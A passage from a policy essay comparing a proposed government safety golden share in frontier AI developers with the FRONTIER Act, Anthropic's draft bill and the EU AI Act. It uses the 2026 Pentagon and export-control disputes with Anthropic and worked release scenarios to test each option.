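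Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case in October. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thought the court probably would. The designation remains in force. Anthropic says the blacklisting has cost it billions of dollars in business, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

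In June, the Commerce Department used another power, export-control law. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a paper from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes a letter in which Lutnick ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including its own foreign employees. The order came three days after Fable 5 went on sale and followed a disagreement over a way to get round the model's safeguards. Anthropic could not easily separate foreign users from American ones, so it cut off everyone.

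A government with these powers doesn't need a golden share to put pressure on a developer. Lutnick's letter cut off customers around the world from a model, without an independent evaluator having to find a danger first. A narrow safety share would therefore add fairly little to the US government's power to coerce developers. This weakens one of the main objections to the share, but also the case for it, because an official whose objection fails under the charter could send an export-control letter instead.

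A golden share with poorly drafted limits could still have made the February dispute worse. If Anthropic had been waiting for consent to release a new model when Hegseth made his demand, the government could have used its veto to delay the model on safety grounds until the company lifted its own safety restriction and let the armed forces use Claude in autonomous weapons.

### Which safeguards work against which abuses

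A closed list of the decisions the holder can veto is the best protection against a broadly worded purpose. The holder can't block a price rise or an office closure by calling it dangerous, because those decisions aren't on the list. But the company and the courts must be able to read the definitions. RUSI points out that Trump's June executive order on model testing sets the threshold for the models it covers in a classified document. If a charter did the same, officials could extend the veto to more models without anyone outside knowing.

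The list also needs protection against later additions. The charter could require approval from shareholders and the legislature for any new veto, and a year's delay before it took effect. A government seeking an immediate concession would gain little by demanding a power it could not use for a year. The delay would also slow the response to a new danger, though the temporary objection for unlisted dangers would partly cover that gap.

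Requiring an outside technical finding makes it much harder to invent a danger. A holder that had to produce an evaluator's report before objecting could not have relied on the defence department's memorandum alone. The department's risk assessment rested mainly on the claim that Anthropic had back-door access to Claude after the department installed it. The government later backed away from this claim, and Lin found it undisputed that Anthropic had no such access. An evaluator could have checked the claim before the department acted. The holder could still be selective. If two developers' models both gave substantial help with a weapon, it might block only the model from the developer whose chief executive had criticised the president. The holder's written reasons should therefore explain how it treated earlier models with similar results.

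Published reasons help a court detect a false explanation, as Lin did when she compared the memorandum with the government's conduct. They are much less useful if the legal ground is broad. The D.C. Circuit also examined a memorandum by the same official, Emil Michael, but found ample support for the designation because the law it applied covered more. A company that wants protection from pretexts should care more about the wording of the trigger than the length of the explanation.

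None of this stops an official from making a private threat, because he hasn't yet made a decision he has to explain. The charter could require both the holder and the company to log every contact about a reserved decision and publish the log within, say, 30 days, with technical secrets removed. The duty has to apply to both sides, since a company that has just given in to an official may not want to embarrass him. The holder's duty should also cover messages passed on by other officials.

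Logging would work better if a threat had legal consequences. The charter could treat a recorded threat to object as an actual objection. The holder would then have to support it with an evaluator's finding and go to court within five days, or lose the right to object on that ground. This would discourage officials from making threats without evidence. Officials with real concerns about a model would also have to word them carefully, so the rule should exempt ordinary questions and requests for test results.

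A ban on trading the veto for concessions is meant to prevent bargains like Lawson's. The holder could attach conditions to its consent only if they reduced the danger the evaluator had found. It could ask for stronger safeguards against biological misuse, but not for a data centre, a cheaper government contract or changes to the model's answers about the president. Any other promise would be unenforceable, and the company would have to disclose it. Under this rule, Italy could not have made lending to Italian businesses a condition of UniCredit's merger.

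The ban must cover contract terms as well as money. The D.C. Circuit treated Anthropic's refusal of a contract term as a legitimate reason to exclude the company, so developers can't rely on free-speech law to protect them from this kind of bargain.

If the holder cannot appoint a director, it cannot exert the informal influence that a seat on Weimeng's board makes possible. It would lose a source of early warnings, but the charter already gives it notice of important decisions and access to the test results. Most of the extra information a director could provide, such as sales plans and arguments about pay, would be irrelevant to a safety veto.

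An expiry date makes an obsolete veto less likely to survive through neglect. It also reduces the holder's bargaining power as the date approaches, as Ridley found with Jaguar. A short term has a serious drawback for AI, because models may be more dangerous in five years than they are now. A share could last five years and continue only if the legislature renewed it on the same or narrower terms. If broader terms were allowed, each renewal would be a chance to add powers.

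A fast appeal protects a company only if the judge rules while the release still matters. Anthropic obtained its injunction in San Francisco 17 days after it sued, but it waited more than six months for the D.C. Circuit's decision and lost. UniCredit won its challenge to two conditions but abandoned its bid anyway. After 12 weeks, a developer with a new model would be in much the same position as UniCredit, because its rivals would have released newer models. The charter should therefore set a date for the hearing and make the objection lapse if the holder causes a delay.

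### What the safeguards leave open

The largest gap is that the government has other powers over developers. A charter can limit what the holder does with the golden share, but not how the defence department buys software or how the Commerce Department controls exports. An official could phone a developer and mention a pending export licence without mentioning the share. The log would include the call only if the company could show that it was connected to a reserved decision.

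Companies may also try to please the government holding the share before anyone asks. A developer that expects a difficult review might soften its model's answers about the president or announce a factory in a politically useful state. No official has made a threat or a bargain, so there is nothing to log or forbid. Tying the veto to a precise trigger, such as a score on a biology test, reduces the temptation because flattery can't change the score. But some temptation will remain while the same government buys the company's products and decides whether to approve its mergers.

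Officials could also put pressure on the evaluator. If the government pays for the evaluator and can replace its head, an official may be able to get the finding he wants. A budget fixed for several years and a rule letting the company ask a second evaluator to repeat a disputed test would both help. But few organisations can do this work, and most need the government or the developers as customers.

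Another weakness, according to RUSI, is that each developer negotiates with the government alone. After a dispute like Anthropic's, a company is poorly placed to refuse the next request, and its rivals may see a chance to win its contracts. If the government held identical golden shares in every frontier developer, special treatment would be easier to notice because the logs and reasons would be comparable. The companies would also share an interest in resisting misuse of the veto, although they may still prefer to see a competitor in trouble.

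### The veto that nobody uses

Many of these safeguards make objecting more work. The holder has to obtain a technical finding, write reasons, go to court within days and risk losing in public. If it does nothing, the standstill expires and the developer releases its model, usually without any visible harm. A timid official, or one who wants the country's developers to stay ahead of China, could let every model through and never have to explain why.

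A long period without objections is hard to interpret. Developers may be withholding dangerous models because they expect a veto, just as Southern Company dropped its plan for National Power before Ian Lang had refused anything. Or the tests may be too weak, the trigger may be too strict, or the holder may have stopped paying attention.

Suppose frontier developers together submit ten covered releases a year, and each release has an independent 5% chance of meeting the trigger. The chance that none would meet it in the first two years is 36%, so the public could learn very little from two years without a veto. Over eight years, the chance falls below 2%. If there had still been no veto by then, someone should be asking whether it works, but a model that the holder wrongly allowed could have done its damage years earlier.

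The holder should therefore publish a signed decision on every covered release, including those it allows. If the evaluator finds a listed danger and the holder doesn't object, the holder should have to justify its inaction to the legislature within a few days. Setting a target for the number of objections would be a mistake, since the holder could meet it by blocking harmless models.

Exercises would provide earlier evidence. The evaluator could occasionally send the holder a realistic file on an invented model that meets the trigger, and record whether the holder prepared a valid objection in time. In 2015 undercover investigators got mock weapons or explosives past American airport screeners in 67 of 70 attempts, according to ABC News. Nobody could have told how badly the screening worked from the absence of recent hijackings. A holder that missed several invented dangers would need better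 staff, or would need to be replaced, before a real danger arose.

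## A draft safety share and a statute tested on the same five decisions

A legislature can give the government power to stop a dangerous AI model without a share, as the EU has already done. In autumn 2026, a bill and a rival draft were circulating in Washington, and they differ from each other almost as much as either differs from a safety share.

### Powers that governments already have

The EU's AI Act covers general-purpose models offered in the EU, wherever the developer has its headquarters. Article 93 lets the European Commission ask a developer to restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. A developer that ignores the request risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers can challenge the Commission's decisions in the EU courts. The Commission's enforcement powers took effect in August 2026.

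Developers don't need the Commission's approval before releasing a model, so the Commission will usually act after the model is on the market. Just Security's *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed* criticises the Act for requiring developers to reduce systemic risks without specifying how large the reduction must be or how to measure it. The Commission may also restrict a model where "necessary and appropriate", a standard hardly more precise than the golden-share rules that the Court of Justice rejected, although those cases concerned national restrictions on investment.

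The United States has no comparable law. The reviews in President Trump's June 2026 executive order are voluntary, as Mollenkamp reported for CQ Roll Call, so a developer can decline them without breaking any rule.

However, the government's export-control letter to Anthropic had taken Fable 5 off the market by 13 June, according to *Government Order Shuts Down Fable 5 Despite Anthropic's Objections* (Montti, 2026). *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that customers began to regain access on 1 July. The Commerce Department never explained the controls, according to *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* (Zafar, 2026). The suspension lasted at least 18 days, nearly as long as the 21-day standstill proposed for published weights, and it interrupted customers already using the model.

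### The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft

In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei asked for a power to block or reverse releases that would cover only four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. He also wanted protection against political favouritism. Anthropic's companion page of the same title proposed fines tied to a company's global revenue.

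The main bill before Congress is the House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on 23 July with four colleagues from both parties, according to the Office of Rep. Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). The bill would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use after finding an "imminent catastrophic risk".

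The secretary would begin with a provisional order, which takes effect as soon as the developer receives it and lasts up to 45 days. It requires only a preliminary determination, and the secretary can skip advance notice if the danger is too urgent to wait. The developer has 10 days to request a hearing. The secretary, or an official the secretary picks, must hold the hearing and decide within 30 days of the request. At the hearing, the secretary must show that "adequate evidence" supports the order.

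A final order requires a written finding and lasts 90 days. The secretary can renew it only by making a new finding. The developer can challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, which may cancel it if it is arbitrary or unlawful. Until the final order is issued, no court can review the provisional order, except on some constitutional claims.

The word "imminent" restricts the secretary less than it seems to. The FRONTIER Act defines an imminent catastrophic risk as one that is "present or impending", and its definition of catastrophic risk closely follows California's. On a literal reading, the risk has to exist now, but nobody has to be about to carry out an attack.

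The bill also creates licensed private evaluators. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), each of the largest developers would have to retain one and give it access to records at any time. An evaluator that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the secretary.

Under Anthropic's own draft, which Politico published on 16 October, a court would review a block before it took effect instead of afterwards. The Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court and prove a foreseeable and imminent risk of harm above the thresholds in California's law. The risk would have to come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its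 ‘safety first’ approach*, adds that the court would decide "without deference" to the department or the evaluators. The court would have to consider how a block would harm the developer, its users and the public, but the draft does not require it to consider the harm of leaving the model available.

Anthony Cimino, who heads Anthropic's federal affairs team, defended the court's role as a guard against abuse but conceded that the standard of proof "can't be so high that the power never gets used when it's needed". Mowshowitz (2026), who quotes him in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, wants the government to block first and argue afterwards, because some AI accidents would be irreversible. Anthropic has promised to rewrite the draft's provisions overriding state law and remains open to changes on blocking.

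### A draft share clause

A charter article for a safety share could be fairly short, with the tests and definitions in schedules:

1. **The share.** The company issues one safety share to an independent trustee. The share carries no dividend, no ordinary vote and no right to appoint a director.
2. **Listed decisions.** The company has no power to do any of the following until it has notified the agency, the trustee and the evaluator and the standstill has ended:
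   - (a) release a covered model or materially increase what a released one can do;
   - (b) use a covered model internally on a large scale or let it alter important systems unsupervised;
   - (c) publish or transfer a covered model's weights;
   - (d) start a large training run that is likely to increase a danger found in an earlier model;
   - (e) weaken a published safety or security commitment;
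   - (f) move covered work to an entity that has not issued the same share.
3. **Standstill.** The standstill lasts 21 days for (c) and (f) and five days for the rest. It starts when all three bodies have the final model or plan and the scheduled documents. The trustee may extend it once, by ten days, if the evaluator reports a specific sign of danger. The agency and the trustee may end it early.
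4. **Trigger.** An objection requires a finding by the evaluator that the decision would cross a scheduled danger threshold or, under (e), would reduce protection against a scheduled harm.
5. **Objection.** The agency proposes an objection with published reasons. It takes effect when the trustee signs it, and it lapses unless the agency or the trustee sues within five days.
6. **Proof.** The objectors must show that the trigger is more likely than not to be met. If the company wants to publish weights that come close to a threshold, it must show that the model is below it.
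7. **Later evidence.** The agency and the trustee may object to a model already on the company's own service if the evaluator makes a new finding.
8. **Limits.** No objection or condition may concern a model's opinions, prices, customers, staff or location, or the terms of a government contract. A condition must reduce the danger that the evaluator found.
9. **Changes.** Nobody may alter this article, by merger or otherwise, without the consent of the agency and the trustee. The share expires after five years unless the legislature renews it on the same or narrower terms.

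The article leaves out the temporary objection for unlisted dangers and the public log of contacts with officials because both need longer wording. It also assumes that the company has knowingly accepted the burden of proof for weights. Five days is too short to test a model from scratch, so the evaluator would need access during the developer's own testing and could use the standstill to check the final version.

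The FRONTIER Act is the best statute to compare with this clause because it gives the government a direct power to block and its text is public.

### A model that crosses a biology threshold

Suppose a developer wants to offer a new model through its own service. The evaluator finds that the model would substantially help a novice make a known pathogen, even with the safeguards switched on.

Under the share, the agency has until the fifth day to propose an objection and get the trustee's signature. The release stays blocked while the agency and trustee go to court, where they have to prove that the model more likely than not crosses the threshold. Either side can appeal. The company can resubmit the model if it fixes the safeguards.

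Under the bill, the evaluator would refer its finding to the commerce secretary, who could block the model the same day with a provisional order, which doesn't require a technical assessment. The developer could argue its case at the hearing, but might have to wait 45 days before asking a judge to review the evidence.

The people in charge could probably stop this release with either power. The bill would work better against a danger that no existing test measures. Under the share, the company reaches a judge sooner and the government must meet a stricter standard of proof.

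Anthropic's draft would make the case harder to win. The department could show that the model helps novices but, without evidence that anyone was planning an attack, might struggle to persuade a judge that catastrophe was imminent.

The bill's penalties are stronger than anything the charter can impose. A developer that defied an order would face a civil penalty of up to $10 million a day, or $300 million over 30 days. A company that expected to gain $500 million from a month's head start might accept that cost, but people who wilfully broke the order could go to prison for up to ten years.

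### Publishing weights

A developer decides on Monday to publish a covered model's weights on Friday. The draft clause would not allow this, because the company must wait 21 days after handing over the final model. The evaluator would test the model without safeguards. If the agency and the trustee objected, the weights would stay private until the court ruled, and a company whose model came close to a threshold would have to prove that the model was below it.

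The FRONTIER Act has no standstill. Under the Act, releasing weights may count as a "substantial modification", which can require the developer to publish a report on the model's abilities and risks, but the developer may publish that report at the same time as the weights. The secretary could stop the release of the weights only by learning of the plan and issuing an order before Friday. The evaluator has 72 hours to make a referral, which could use up most of that time, and a developer below the highest size tier is not required to have a licensed evaluator.

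An order issued on Saturday would bind the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone who knowingly acted with them. It would also cover modified versions of the model. It would not bind a stranger who had downloaded the file and was working alone.

The share therefore does much better in this case, if the developer has issued one. Congress could remove most of the difference by adding a 21-day notice rule to the bill. Anthropic's approach would need the same rule even more, because the department would also have to get a court order before Friday.

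### Dropping a promised security measure

Another developer has promised that two employees must approve every copy of a model's weights. It now wants to let a single employee approve a copy.

The company would have to notify the agency, the trustee and the evaluator five days before making the change. The evaluator would compare the old rule with the new one and might find that the new rule made theft easier. If the agency and the trustee objected, a court would decide whether the company had offered equally strong protection another way, such as hardware that limits how much anyone can copy.

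Under the bill, a large developer must publish a safety framework and comply with it, but it can also rewrite the framework. It must publish its reasons within 30 days after a significant change. The Commerce Department would set minimum requirements, including some for the security of weights, but the developer could still drop a protection that went beyond them. The secretary could intervene only if the weaker rule created an imminent catastrophic risk, which would be hard to show for one approval rule.

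If the company stopped requiring two approvals without changing its framework, it would break the law. The federal attorney general and participating state attorneys general could enforce a penalty of up to $1 million per violation per day. Under the share, the agency and the trustee could seek an injunction to restore the rule.

This is a case for having both the share and the bill, because the share preserves promises that a careful company chose to make and the bill sets minimum requirements for large developers that promised very little.

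### An official dislikes the model's political answers

An official tells a developer that its new model is unfair to the president and that the release will go more smoothly if the answers change. Under the share, the official would need a finding of a scheduled danger, and an opinion about the president doesn't count as one. The trustee should refuse to sign. If the trustee signed anyway, the agency or the trustee would have to defend the objection in court within five days or let it lapse.

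A political complaint does not meet the bill's definition of catastrophic risk either. But a dishonest secretary could instead cite a danger from hacking and issue a provisional order based on a preliminary determination, without a technical assessment. The secretary must give reasons and inform Congress within three days, and cannot issue a second provisional order on the same facts. Those rules limit the abuse to about six weeks, which may be long enough to make a developer change the answers.

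The developer might not be able to get free-speech protection during those weeks. The bill preserves claims that Section 8 itself, or the secretary's authority, violates the Constitution, but a claim that the secretary used a valid power to punish one company for its views does not clearly fit that wording. Anthropic, which won a court ruling in August that the government had retaliated against it, has a reason to prefer a draft in which the department must persuade a judge first.

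The FRONTIER Act offers a protection that a charter cannot. It would make Section 8 the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model on the ground that it poses an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue over any other restriction imposed on that ground. If the Commerce Department had sent its June export-control letter for that reason, this rule would have made the letter unenforceable. A letter with no stated reason would be harder to challenge, because the developer would first have to prove the reason.

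### Refusing military contract terms

Suppose a developer refuses to let the armed forces use its model in autonomous weapons, as Anthropic did in February. Refusing to sign a contract isn't a listed decision, so the share gives nobody a veto over it. If the developer were also waiting to release a model, the limits clause would bar the agency and the trustee from demanding the contract terms in exchange for letting the release go ahead.

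The bill doesn't let the secretary force a company to accept a contract either. An order restricting the model would need a finding of imminent catastrophic risk, and the developer could eventually challenge the order in court. The bill also excludes "lawful activity of the Federal Government" from its definition of catastrophic risk, so the secretary couldn't block a model because of how the armed forces might lawfully use it.

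Neither the share nor the bill would stop the defence department from blacklisting the developer. The department's stated reason for blacklisting Anthropic was possible interference with the product, not catastrophic risk, so the bill's rule against using other powers would probably not apply. The developer would have to sue as Anthropic did, with the same risk that two courts would disagree. Congress could specifically ban such retaliation, but a company's charter can't bind the defence department.

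### What the waiting would cost

A standstill delays safe models as well as dangerous ones. Suppose a developer makes twelve covered releases a year, evenly spaced, with no objections or extensions.

| Illustration: standstill | Total waiting time in a year | Share of the year with a finished model waiting | Releases in a year if all work stops during each wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 days for every release | 252 days | 69% | 7.1 |
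| 5 days for every release | 60 days | 16% | 10.3 |
| 5 days for ten, 21 days for two publications of weights | 92 days | 25% | 9.6 |

The total of 252 days overstates the delay. Developers normally work on the next model while they finish the last one, so each model would reach customers three weeks late, but the delays would not accumulate. The last column shows the opposite extreme, in which no useful work gets done during the standstill. A real developer would be much closer to the first case and could spend part of the time preparing its launch.

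A three-week wait still matters when a rival can release a similar model on the day it is ready. Applying the long standstill only to weights would cut this developer's total wait by 160 days a year.

Anthropic has announced a comparable delay for itself. On 30 November 2026, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei wrote that the company would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research to make AI more capable. For twelve models, the waits would total 168 days. Because a new model may help build the next one, delaying its use inside the company could burden Anthropic more than an equally long delay in releasing it to customers.

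The announcement is modest evidence that a leading developer can tolerate a pause of about this length. Anthropic calls the pause an experiment and can end it at any time, and no outsider can use the 14 days to object. The draft clause's five-day standstill for large-scale internal use would fit inside that period, so the share might add almost no delay to this decision.

### Rivals, foreign developers and open weights

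The FRONTIER Act would let the secretary block a model from any developer in American or foreign commerce that has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, whereas a share binds only the developers that issue it. The Act's duties would increase with a developer's size. Large developers, with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years, would have to publish a framework and undergo an annual audit. The provisions on licensed evaluators would apply to companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending.

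The Commerce Department could raise these thresholds but not lower them. If better methods let a company train a dangerous model with less computing, Congress would have to change the law to cover it. Anthropic proposed starting at 10^25 operations, a tenth of the bill's figure. The share's threshold depends on test results, so it would not need an amendment when training became more efficient.

A law that covers everyone can also protect the companies that helped write it. Holger Mueller, an analyst quoted by SiliconANGLE, suspected that Amodei's proposal was a market leader's attempt to keep its position. The bill's size tiers partly address this concern by exempting smaller developers from the most expensive duties. Under a voluntary share, the company that accepts the restriction bears the burden, so a market leader would have less to gain by proposing one.

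Both the share and the bill would have limited power over foreign developers. The US government cannot write a share into the charter of DeepSeek, the Chinese company that published a model's weights in January 2025. The bill could cover DeepSeek if it did business with Americans, and the government could restrict its American operations. But an American order would not make a company in China withhold its weights, and people elsewhere could copy them as soon as it published them. The European Commission similarly can fine a foreign developer that sells in the EU but cannot recall weights that the developer has already published.

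A statute would reach American open-weight developers more easily than a golden share would. A company that has built its business on publishing weights has little reason to volunteer for a share that makes it wait three weeks and prove its model safe, but a law with a standstill would apply whether or not the company agreed.

### Adoption, authority and repeal

A company whose founders control the votes could adopt the share within weeks, although choosing the trustee and writing the schedules would probably take longer.

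Congress has been much slower. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reports that 11 AI bills had cleared committee by 17 September, but none had reached the House floor. LegiScan's *US HB9925* listed the FRONTIER Act as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Like Sanders's bill, the Act will lapse if it doesn't pass by early January 2027. Its emergency order power would take effect on enactment because the bill sets no later start date, but the department would have 180 days to write the rules for evaluators.

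A statute would be slower, but it would give the veto more legitimacy. Elected representatives from both parties would have debated it in public, and voters could punish them for it. A share could come from a private negotiation between a few founders and a few officials. The government would then have a power over the public's access to AI that no legislature had approved, and other developers would have had no say in its terms. Congress could fix much of this by authorising the share, but the share would then lose most of its speed advantage.

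It is harder to say whether the share or the statute would last longer. Congress can repeal a statute with a majority in each house and the president's signature, though it often fails to get them. A president can revoke an executive order alone. Under the draft clause, the company can't remove the share by itself, but the agency and the trustee can together give it up without anyone else's approval. A government that wanted to please the industry would need only a cooperative trustee, or could wait for the five-year term to end. The charter should therefore require the legislature's approval for early cancellation as well as for renewal.

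A safety share might also become useless against imminent catastrophic risks if Congress passed the FRONTIER Act in its present form. Section 8 would be the only way for federal officials to restrict a model over such a risk, so an agency that proposed an objection under the share would probably be acting outside Section 8. Its objection to a model that helped people make pathogens would then be unenforceable. An objection to a weaker security promise might survive, since it need not depend on an imminent catastrophe. According to Stanciuc, Anthropic's draft similarly bars other agencies and officials from suspending a model. For the share to work alongside either text, legislators would have to name it as an exception.
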